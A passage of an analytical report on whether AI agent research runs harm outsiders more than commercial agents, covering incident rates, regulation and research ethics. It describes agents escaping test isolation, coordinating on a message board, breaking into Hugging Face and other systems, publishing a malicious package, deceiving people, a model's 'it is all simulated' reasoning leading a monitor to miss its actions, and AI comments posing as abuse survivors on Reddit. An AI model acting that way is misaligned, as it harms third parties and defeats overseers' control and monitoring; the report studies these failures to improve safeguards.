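| The wider collection of transcripts | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Runs that did have an open connection | 7 of an unknown number | Unknown |

The second rate is about 2,900 times lower than the first because most of the added transcripts came from agents that were unlikely to reach an outsider. The third rate is the relevant one for planning an experiment on the live internet. Measuring how much harm research has already added requires only the number of victims and how badly each one suffered, not a rate.

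Even the number of victims is uncertain. OpenAI reports that one of its models broke into a real website during a test by Irregular, the outside firm that also built Anthropic's faulty evaluations. As in Anthropic's case, the site's name matched that of a fictional target. Neither company names the victim, so adding their totals could count the same organisation twice. OpenAI does not give the number of runs either.

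### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face was larger than any of these. In July, OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards on hard hacking tasks. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate got around the controls, exchanged messages and entered Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained limited private data and credentials. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity.

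METR found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which roughly 1,200 used the main message board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible.

If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 90,000, then between 0.8% and 3.5% of the agents joined the attack. This range doesn't reliably indicate what an isolated agent would do, because the agents recruited and instructed one another. They took part in a single incident, with one main victim. The number of incidents is more useful for estimating how often agents harm outsiders, while the number of agents involved is more useful for judging how far misconduct spreads once it starts.

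The attack also shows that the rate of harm depends strongly on the task. The set had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. The agents in AISI's misconfigured runs and the early Opus 4.6 were also working on tasks that seemed or had become impossible. A harm rate measured on tasks that agents can finish may therefore understate the risk of a project that gives them an unreachable goal. However, AI Village's agents have had impossible goals without breaking into anyone's systems.

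### What happened when Anthropic recreated the conditions

In September, Anthropic tested whether its models would repeat the behaviour. It built a simulated internet instead of rerunning the faulty set-up, and gave the models a hacking task they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. An AI auditor ran each simulation and tried to draw out misconduct. Anthropic then counted the runs that contained at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious file, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

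Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of the eight models, at 12%.

These percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the auditor was looking for misconduct. Anthropic also does not know how often customers' agents meet an impossible task with unclear permissions. In a separate discussion of audits, it adds that a model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation. In every harmful run of the simulated hacking task, the model's written reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 described the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Since everything was in fact simulated, someone could argue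 the model did nothing wrong.

Mythos 5's stated belief that nothing was real explains only part of what it did. Anthropic researchers returned to the point in the original transcript where the model was about to commit to publishing its malicious package, added evidence that the internet was real, and let it continue. It acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. When told explicitly that the system was on the public internet, it stopped using the original route, but in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

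The results for Mythos 5 vary enormously from one setting to another.

| Setting | Could outsiders be harmed? | Share of Mythos 5 runs with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's test, with open internet access | Yes | 21% took unsanctioned action |
| Simulated hacking task with no permitted solution | No | 82% took severely harmful action |
| Simulated coding tasks that required crossing a boundary | No | About 60% tried to cross it |
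| Simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack | No | 0% attacked |

None of these figures can be taken as the model's rate of harm in a shop or an email campaign. Even a single sentence of instructions can change the result. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of continuations if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. AISI gave its agents no specific instruction about how to use the internet, so its 21% figure might have been lower with one, at least for a while.

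Mythos 5 was also worse than Anthropic's other models in the hacking simulation. Anthropic thinks one likely reason is that Anthropic left out some training exercises meant to teach the model to accept failure, which it now regards as a mistake. An average over many models would hide this difference between them. A comparison between research and commercial use should therefore use the same model for both, or it may measure a difference in training.

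### Commercial and everyday use

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) provides some of the best evidence on everyday use. It catalogues 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention, either through deception or by knowingly exceeding its scope. It excludes tests designed to provoke misconduct.

| Source of the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
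| Anthropic's system cards, which describe how the company tested a model | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that asked to remain anonymous | 2 |

METR believes that most of the 24 incidents from public documents occurred in real use. This may include internal use by an AI company's employees as well as commercial use, and monitoring employees differs from monitoring customers. In 25 of the 44 cases the agent both overreached and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

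METR's catalogue shows what kinds of misconduct happen but not how often. METR found more than 100 successful attempts at cheating in its own tests and included only those it thought most interesting. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic. This is better evidence that Anthropic publishes details than that its agents behave worse. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

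OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* reports on a study that counted a larger number, 698 incidents, in transcripts that users chose to share, with a fivefold rise in six months. People share a conversation because something odd happened in it, so the study cannot give the proportion of all conversations that go wrong. The rise is also hard to interpret without knowing how much use grew. If use grew tenfold over the same period, the rate of incidents would have halved. OraCore leaves open whether incidents will keep rising as more people use agents or better safeguards will slow the rise.

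Known harms from products and private agents come mostly from individual users' own accounts, such as Summer Yue's about her inbox. A third party who receives a false claim from someone's agent may never learn that an agent wrote it. AISI says there is no clear indication that activity like its own incident has occurred outside testing, but this is weak reassurance if few people could notice it.

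Anthropic got more direct evidence by running its commercial safeguards on the transcripts of its first three incidents. The classifiers it uses with some of its released models would have blocked all three, usually near the beginning, because the instructions openly described an attack. Even when Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session.

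A second safeguard, which checks the actions of the coding agent Claude Code when it works without approvals, gave more mixed results. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic concluded that the safeguard would have caught two of the three incidents.

So a customer who had set the same tasks through a product with safeguards would very probably have caused less harm, but the same is not true of someone who runs an open-weight model at home without filters. The conclusion is also limited to hacking, which the classifiers are built to recognise. A hacking filter would not flag an agent that misleads a job applicant or sends hundreds of unwanted emails, so commercial safeguards may give little protection against the harms that field experiments have caused.

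### Detection, selective reporting and rare disasters

A harmful event enters the public record only if someone notices it and someone then publishes it. The published rate is therefore the true rate multiplied by both of those probabilities. If the probabilities differ between research runs and commercial agents, comparing the published rates can be badly misleading.

| | Research runs | Commercial runs |
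|---|---|---|
| True rate of harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that someone notices | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of publication once noticed | 50% | 1% |
| Published rate | About 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 10 million |

In this example, research runs are 10 times as dangerous, but public reports make them look 4,500 times as dangerous. Public reports could also understate the relative danger of research runs, for instance if a company publishes few of its research incidents while angry customers publicise their own.

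Researchers miss events too. Anthropic's first review missed an incident, and one of its monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Counts that rely on such monitors will tend to omit cases in which the model's reasoning mistakenly justifies its actions.

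Publication also depends on what companies expect to happen afterwards. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate and could redact non-public information. METR states that, except where noted in its report, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that it considered future cooperation while editing the report, since harsh treatment could discourage companies from inviting investigators. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, so the cluster of reports in summer 2026 may partly reflect a burst of searching.

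Even with perfect reporting, a limited number of runs can't rule out a rare disaster. By the 3/n rule, if 122 independent runs pass without a disaster, its chance is probably below about 2.5% per run. If the disaster would cost $100 million, the expected loss could still be as high as $2.5 million per run. AISI's runs were linked, so the upper limit on the chance should be higher than 2.5%. Finding no harm in July is good news, but it doesn't show that the expected loss from repeating the test would be low.

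A count of harms omits failed attempts, which are also evidence of risk. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If reviewers caught 95% of malicious changes like the one AISI's agent proposed, a single attempt would have a 5% chance of success, but ten attempts would have about a 40% chance of at least one success.

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, places recent incidents at Level 2 of a five-level scale for loss of control that starts at Level 0. The scale helps in judging severity but doesn't give a rate. It grades the type of behaviour, so the grade would be the same whether the behaviour occurred once in a hundred runs or once in a hundred million.

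### What the data can and cannot compare

A capable model with open internet access, no filters and a hacking task it cannot finish is far more likely to act against outsiders than the same model behind a product's safeguards. AISI's counts and Anthropic's replays of its incidents both support this, and the difference is probably large for Mythos 5. The comparison is also evidence that researchers can create risks by loosening limits, at least in capability tests.

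The known break-ins can't show whether field experiments are riskier than commercial deployment, because none occurred in a field experiment and nobody has measured harmful commercial events against a known amount of use. Even at a very low rate, commercial agents could cause more break-ins than the known total from research. Muse's agents run for 75 million agent-days a month. If they broke into an outside organisation once every 10 million agent-days, they would cause seven or eight break-ins a month, compared with four organisations broken into across all the research runs that Anthropic searched. There is no evidence that this is happening, but the victims might not know, since the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not detected its models' intrusions.

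To settle whether research runs cause harm more often than commercial agents, companies and researchers would have to count incidents using a shared definition that covers unwanted contact and deception as well as break-ins, and that separates attempts from completed harm. They should divide each count by the time agents spend with real access to outsiders. They would also have to record the model, safeguards and approvals behind each count, and treat runs that influenced one another as a single group.

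Anthropic's search suggests that the work is technically possible. A first scan reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. A company could apply a similar method to a random sample of commercial sessions, with protections for customers' privacy, and check the results against complaints from third parties. Measuring rare events would take a very large sample. If there were one break-in per 10 million agent-days, a company would have to search 100 million agent-days, or roughly 40 days of Muse's use, to find about ten, even if the search missed nothing. Common harms such as unwanted emails would need a much smaller sample, and a company could publish a useful rate for them from a few weeks of sampled sessions.

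## Whether experiments are better monitored than commercial agents

Two of the three positions assume that researchers control their agents while commercial agents run largely unchecked. This assumption covers both monitoring, which means that a person or program can see what an agent does, and control, which means that someone can stop a harmful action before it reaches a third party.

### How long operators took to notice

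The capability tests that went wrong in 2026 are a poor advertisement for either.

| Test | When the agents acted | When the operator found out | Longest delay | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 25–28 | July 28 | 3 days | A general security alert |
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July 11–13 | July 20 | 9 days | A security alert, then a comparison of stolen credentials |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | July 23–24 | About 3 months | A review of old transcripts |
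| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months | A wider review |

AISI responded fastest. Its security system raised an alert because data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. But AISI admits that nobody had built monitoring for the test itself. The agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and a less conspicuous method might have gone unnoticed for longer.

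Even a response within an hour can be too slow to prevent harm. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour, according to Anthropic, and 15 systems installed it in that time. A team that reacted as quickly as AISI's would have stopped the agent at about the time the package registry's own security system removed the package.

Logs provide little protection if nobody reads them. Anthropic had the evidence for months before it began its review on July 23. It found suspicious transcripts that day and identified all three incidents the next day.

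Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5 OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal system for distributing software. It shut that system down, closed the gaps it had found and resumed hacking tests on July 7, but by the next day agents had found another way out.

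Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Outsiders also did much of the monitoring in other cases. A volunteer moderator cleaned up the German wiki, and a software maintainer rejected the malicious code from AISI's test.

Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks people have grouped together incidents with different causes: a break-out at OpenAI, accidental internet connections at Anthropic and Meta, and a deliberate one at AISI. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. That fits Anthropic and mostly fits AISI, although AISI did have general security alerts. It fits OpenAI less well, because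 OpenAI's staff received a warning two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) faults the monitoring for not alerting the researchers running the evaluation. An alert has to reach someone who understands the test and has the authority to stop it.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, defended AISI's test as "good science and reasonable practice" and approved of its decision to disclose what happened. But he agreed with Martin that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. His comments therefore support running such tests, but they do not support the claim that this one was under control.

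### What commercial products monitor

Controls on hacking were probably tighter for ordinary customers than for the laboratories' own researchers. Anthropic states that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour it found, and its later replays of the transcripts largely supported this. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that customers use. It also found that a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run tested. OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary, and both companies were assessing their own products.

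Some customers do not have these protections. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), certain partners use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, partly for defensive security work. At the end of August, the company was still developing monitoring practices for these partners.

Other companies publish much less. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues documented 30 prominent agents as of December 31, 2025, and looked for public information on eight safety topics for each, such as guardrails, outside testing and known incidents.

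| What the index looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety fields with no public information | 135 of 240 |
| Agents with no published internal safety results | 25 of 30 |
| Agents with no information on outside testing | 23 of 30 |
| Agents with a documented way to pause or stop | 20 of 30 |
| Agents with no usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits | 12 of 30 |

Business platforms had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight topics.

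A company may have run a test even if the field for it is empty, because the researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents themselves. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The figure on usage monitoring may also reflect what customers can see rather than what the provider records.

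The findings on stopping an agent are more relevant to control. Four agents worked autonomously and had no documented way to be stopped, and some business platforms only let the customer stop every agent at once. Two of the five browser agents gave users no way to intervene after a task began. A customer who sees one of these agents writing to the wrong person may have no better remedy than AI Village had.

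Nearly all 30 agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the three companies that provide those models could filter much of this activity, whatever the agents' makers do. Such filters would still miss much of the harm that looks like ordinary work.

Private installations can avoid most of this oversight. Seven of the indexed agents have published source code for the software around the model, so a user could change it, for example by removing a request for approval. If the altered agent uses a commercial model, the model provider's filters still apply. If it uses an open-weight model on the owner's computer, nobody else can see or stop it. "Uncontrolled use" accurately describes an open-weight agent run this way, but not an agent that works behind a large company's filters.

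Monitoring varies just as much among field experiments. A reviewer at Andon Labs rejected an agent's email before it went out, while AI Village's operators changed their email rules only after recipients complained.

### Who answers for the harm

To hold anyone responsible, a victim has to know whose agent it was. People running experiments often provide this information. AI Village's emails named the project. AISI contacted GitHub and other affected parties, and Anthropic notified its three victims within days of finding the incidents, though it initially failed to reach one. By contrast, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 commercial agents disclose by default that they are AI systems. Six agents presented themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, so that a website could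 verify where they came from.

This comparison makes experiments look somewhat better monitored than they are, because outsiders can only judge the experiments they know about, and it was outsiders who revealed the German wiki episode.

Responsibility for a commercial agent may also be divided among its user, the business that offers it, and the companies that built the agent and the model. Martin considers this the larger problem. He told Scientific American that clearer civil liability and better monitoring might deal with the immediate failures in testing, but that society also needs a system of accountability for agents in general use. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to saying that agents "went rogue" because it can hide the human decisions behind an incident, which here included telling the agents to hack and giving them the means to do it.

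#### Ethics review

American universities usually require researchers to get approval from an ethics board before they study people. The federal regulation behind this requirement, the Common Rule, covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities apply similar standards to their other studies. A company or non-profit that uses its own money generally doesn't need such approval. AI Village's emails and Andon Labs' shops therefore didn't need advance approval unless some other rule applied.

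Extending the Common Rule to everyone would leave a second gap. The rule protects "human subjects", roughly the living people whom researchers study by interacting with them or using their private data. If researchers study a stranger's reply to an agent's email, the stranger may well qualify. If they are testing a model's hacking ability, a software maintainer whom the agent deceives by accident may not count as a subject, because the researchers are studying the model. Commercial agents don't get this kind of ethics review either, although a company may review its products voluntarily.

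#### Duties to report incidents

Under state laws, the duty to report AI incidents depends mainly on who developed the model, not on whether it was used in an experiment or a product. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report. Neither law is aimed at private users or at small non-profits that run someone else's model.

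California's definition is also narrow. Three of its four categories involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody would have to fit the fourth category to count. Even a serious loss of private data might therefore go unreported under SB 53, whether a research run or a product caused it.

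#### Civil liability

Civil liability applies to both experimenters and companies, but only after harm has occurred and someone sues. In a typical negligence case, the victim has to show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused a loss. A company that has to rebuild its servers can put a figure on its loss, but someone who spent two minutes on an unwanted email has little reason to hire a lawyer, even if 300 other people lost the same amount of time.

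A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under California's computer-crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI says the case has no merit. Much of the California law concerns people who knowingly access a computer without permission, so a court may have to decide how it applies to a company whose agents did something the company never intended. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states asked it to preserve documents.

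### Whether the EU's research exemption covers these tests

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers and the European Commission disagree about how the Act applies when such a test reaches real systems. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny. He thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service if the agent escaped from a test. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also concludes that the exemption probably puts the break-in outside the Act's reporting rules.

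An unnamed Commission official read the exemption more narrowly, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the AI Act during testing but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. On Scannell's reading, a company could cause serious damage in Europe without breaching the Act, as long as it had not yet released the model. That is a good reason to change the law, but it does not show which reading of the current law is correct.

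The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, meant partly to check that the system complies with the Act. An experiment to see what an agent does with a vague goal fits that definition poorly. For high-risk systems, the Act provides for a testing plan, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* says sets out the people, place, period and monitoring involved. The Act's preamble also calls for participants' informed consent (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 141*). The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so an agent like Mona, which advertised jobs for a Stockholm café, could in principle come under these provisions.

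The exemption for work before release helps field experimenters less when they use models already on the market, as AI Village does, but the Act's main duties for such models fall on the company that made them. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act could also make researchers liable for material they release alongside their papers on sites such as GitHub.

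As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reported that it had been in talks with both by July 31. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office, which gained enforcement powers on August 2, later judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, an argument that might avoid some of the dispute over when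 testing ends. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

### Which new controls would make the claim true

All three organisations have tightened their tests since the summer. AISI is building monitors that can flag or block an action as it happens, and it now requires its staff to justify giving an agent internet access. It is also adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

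Anthropic has installed a filter that looks for attempts to escape a test or use unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside partners who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now keep those models offline by default, verify the set-up before each evaluation and make sure that the task is solvable. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if a connection turns out to be open. A statement such as "You do not have internet access" would then be false and may convince the model that everything it reaches is simulated.

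OpenAI has blocked its riskiest tests from reaching the internet, either directly or through other internal systems. It is also expanding its use of monitors that read models' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a problem, and staff should pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That would have been much better than nine days, but a response that takes up to an hour is still too slow to recall an email or a malicious package.

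Küsters doubts that monitoring models' reasoning offers much practical protection, because spotting misconduct in one transcript is much easier than raising useful alarms across millions. Suppose a laboratory makes a million runs a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in every 1,000. At 30 minutes each, staff would need 500 hours to check each day's 1,000 false alarms. Under that pressure, someone may well dismiss a real alarm, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

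Better task design makes misconduct less likely, but some of AISI's agents misbehaved even on solvable tasks. Narrower network access stops an agent that misbehaves, as long as someone has tested the barrier. Anthropic had mistakenly believed that its agents were offline, so it now asks partners to have the model try to break out, under close supervision, before the real test begins.

Researchers cannot rely on isolation in a field experiment because the agents have to interact with the public. Researchers can still restrict an agent to a list of permitted services, but within those services the most important control is human approval before each message, purchase or publication. The software has to block each action until a person approves it, because an agent may lose or ignore an instruction to ask first.

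Small experiments can check their agents' messages by hand more easily than large companies can. AI Village's agents had counted 157 acts of kindness by Christmas Day, four days into the project. If every act had been an email that took two minutes to check, one person could have checked them all in just over five hours.

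## Whether existing commercial risk can justify adding more

Researchers can keep an experiment's expected harm very low by having a person check every message before an agent sends it. Even if the experiment then adds almost nothing to the harm that commercial agents already cause, that does not show that it is permissible. Many defences of small experiments rely on people already facing similar risks from products, and research ethicists have long disagreed about how much added risk this can justify.

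### Minimal risk and whose daily life counts

The Common Rule (45 CFR 46.102) defines "minimal risk" as a probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort no greater than those "ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine physical or psychological tests. The University of Nevada, Reno's *351. Research Risks* (2026) gives the example of taking a little blood from a healthy person, which is no riskier in a study than in a check-up.

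The classification matters because an ethics board can usually waive consent only when the risk is minimal. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, list four conditions for a waiver:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk.
2. The waiver does not harm the participants' rights or welfare.
3. Researchers could not practicably do the study without it.
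4. Where appropriate, researchers give participants more information afterwards.

The definition does not specify whose daily life it means. The National Academies' *Proposed Revisions to the Common Rule for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2014) traces the dispute to two phrases missing from the text, "general population" and "subjects of the research". The comparison is with the daily lives of the people in the study on the relative reading, and with those of ordinary healthy people in a safe environment on the absolute reading.

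The choice of reading can make a large difference. Suppose people in a safe town have a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious injury each year, and people in a dangerous town have a 1 in 1,000 chance. Researchers plan a study with a 1 in 2,000 chance of the same injury. On the absolute reading, the study's risk is 50 times the limit for minimal risk. On the relative reading, the study counts as minimal risk in the dangerous town, and a board could consider waiving consent there, even though the study would raise each participant's yearly risk by half.

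The relative reading therefore allows dangerous research in settings that are already dangerous. The University of Georgia's *Determining Minimal Risk* (2019) calls this unjust, and the philosopher Loretta Kopelman has made a similar objection. CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"* adds that people who already face greater risks need more protection. UCSF's *Tip Sheet* inserts "of the general population" into the definition of minimal risk, and the University of Washington's *Minimal risk* adopts the absolute reading as policy.

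The absolute reading also has problems. People accept many everyday risks, such as driving to work, because they get something in return, but a study may offer them nothing. In 2005 the bioethicist David Resnik proposed dropping daily life from the definition and keeping only the comparison with routine examinations. David Wendler, another bioethicist, suggested that research on people who cannot consent should be compared in risk with charitable activities, which also benefit others. Binik's *On the Minimal Risk Threshold in Research With Children* rejects both readings and uses children who are "not unduly burdened by their daily lives" as the baseline.

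Binik's proposal is useful here because agents can make the general population less safe. If companies sell so many agents that everyone receives a stream of false or unwanted messages, those messages become part of ordinary life on either reading. An email experiment that needed consent in 2025 might no longer need it in 2027, even though its recipients would lose just as much time. Comparing the experiment with a life that agents do not unduly burden avoids this result, though someone still has to decide how much burden is undue.

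### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested these ideas in an experiment on people who had not agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. Members post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view.

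*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, describes how software picked new posts and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. AI models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

| Condition | What the reply was based on | Share that earned a delta |
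|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post alone | 17% |
| Personalised | The post and the author's inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| Community style | The post, using a model trained on earlier successful comments | 9% |
| Human comments, for comparison | n/a | 3% |

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but discarded those that later disappeared, which left 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, around 70 of the comments on these posts earned a delta, compared with about 13 for the same number of human comments. Profiling each post's author made no clear difference, since generic comments did almost as well as personalized ones.

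In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 AI-written comments that later became public and found that 43% claimed an invented personal identity, such as a profession or an experience as a survivor or immigrant. In one, the AI posed as a man describing his statutory rape at 15. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the researchers who ran the experiment falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

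The experiment had more human control than AI Village's emails. The researchers say one of them reviewed every comment for harm before it went out. Reviewing each message beforehand is therefore not enough if the reviewer sees nothing wrong with a fabricated account of abuse.

#### The defence that anyone could already do it

Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes the researchers as saying they believed the study's benefits "substantially outweigh its risks" and that the persuasive abilities they tested were "already easily accessible to anyone". They added that malicious actors could already use these abilities at scale for far more dangerous purposes, such as manipulating elections.

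The researchers cited the technology's availability as part of a case that the study's benefits were large and its risks low, not as a sufficient justification by itself. Availability supports one claim, that the study gave propagandists no new ability. It has no bearing on the risk to a forum member who believed a fabricated survivor was real, because that person would not have read the comment without the study.

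The forum's moderators replied in a public post, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments and that they would have refused permission if asked. They said the study was unnecessary because OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's data. They also argued that such an experiment affects a community as well as individuals. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, explained that the forum may no longer work if members stop trusting that they are talking to people. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen and rejected the description "low risk".

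In the comments under the article, one reader guessed that the researchers may have won approval by arguing that the forum was already full of automated manipulation, so the study's comments added little harm. Another reader, who moderates other sites, objected to outsiders deciding that a community is "so rotten our rules don't have to be respected". Their disagreement is the dispute over minimal risk applied to a forum. If minimal risk is judged relative to the risks people already face, researchers could add their own bots to a forum overrun by bots.

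#### Whether the study met the conditions for a waiver

The American rules did not govern this Swiss study, but their conditions for waiving consent are useful for assessing it. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, discussed a similar list in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025).

She thought posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, because people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. A defender could reply that members of this forum do read strangers' painful stories, which nobody can verify. That reply depends on the relative reading. It also treats false stories like true ones, even though a reader who changed their mind because of a false story was misled.

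The researchers had a better case on practicability, because labelling each comment as AI-written would have prevented them from measuring how people respond when they think the writer is human. But they could have asked the moderators without alerting every member. Hurst compared this to research in a school, where researchers ask the administration first. Asking was practicable even if the moderators were likely to refuse.

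The researchers did little themselves to inform people afterwards. They wrote to the moderators on March 17, after the study had ended, and the moderators told the community on April 26. Hurst would have required researchers to tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data.

The university's ethics committee had approved the project and advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers later switched from the approved "values based arguments" to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, although it maintained that the insights were important and the risks were minimal. The researchers then decided not to publish.

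Hurst admitted that she was judging in hindsight and might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a therapist or an abuse victim. That is a fair defence of the committee, but a weaker one for the researchers, because they read the comments before posting them.

### Many small additions

Even if each experiment does little harm, many of them together may do a lot. The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". The reading notes on adambrown.info list the mistakes, which are roughly these:

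1. Crediting each person with an equal share of what a group achieves, whatever difference that person made.
2. Counting only the effects of a single act when judging whether its effects make it right or wrong.
3. Ignoring tiny chances that affect many people or recur many times.
4. Assuming that very small effects on others cannot make an act wrong.
5. Assuming the same about effects too small to notice.

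Parfit's best-known example is the Harmless Torturers, which he restates in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft. In the "Bad Old Days", each torturer caused one victim severe pain by turning a switch many times. Now each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. No torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, yet the victims suffer as much as before. Parfit thinks the torturers act just as wrongly as they used to.

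Unwanted messages from agents can add up in the same way. Suppose 1,000 research groups each run an agent that emails the same 300 well-known programmers, and each email wastes two minutes. No group takes more than two minutes from anyone, but together they take about 33 hours from each programmer. Parfit recommends imagining that the whole effect of one's own act falls on a single person. In this example, each group would be taking ten hours from one stranger, which few researchers would do without asking.

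Parfit also describes a case in which an addition really makes no difference. People pour pints of water into a cart that will carry it to thirsty men in a desert. While the cart has room, each pint gives every man a little more to drink. Once the cart is full, adding another pint only makes a pint overflow.

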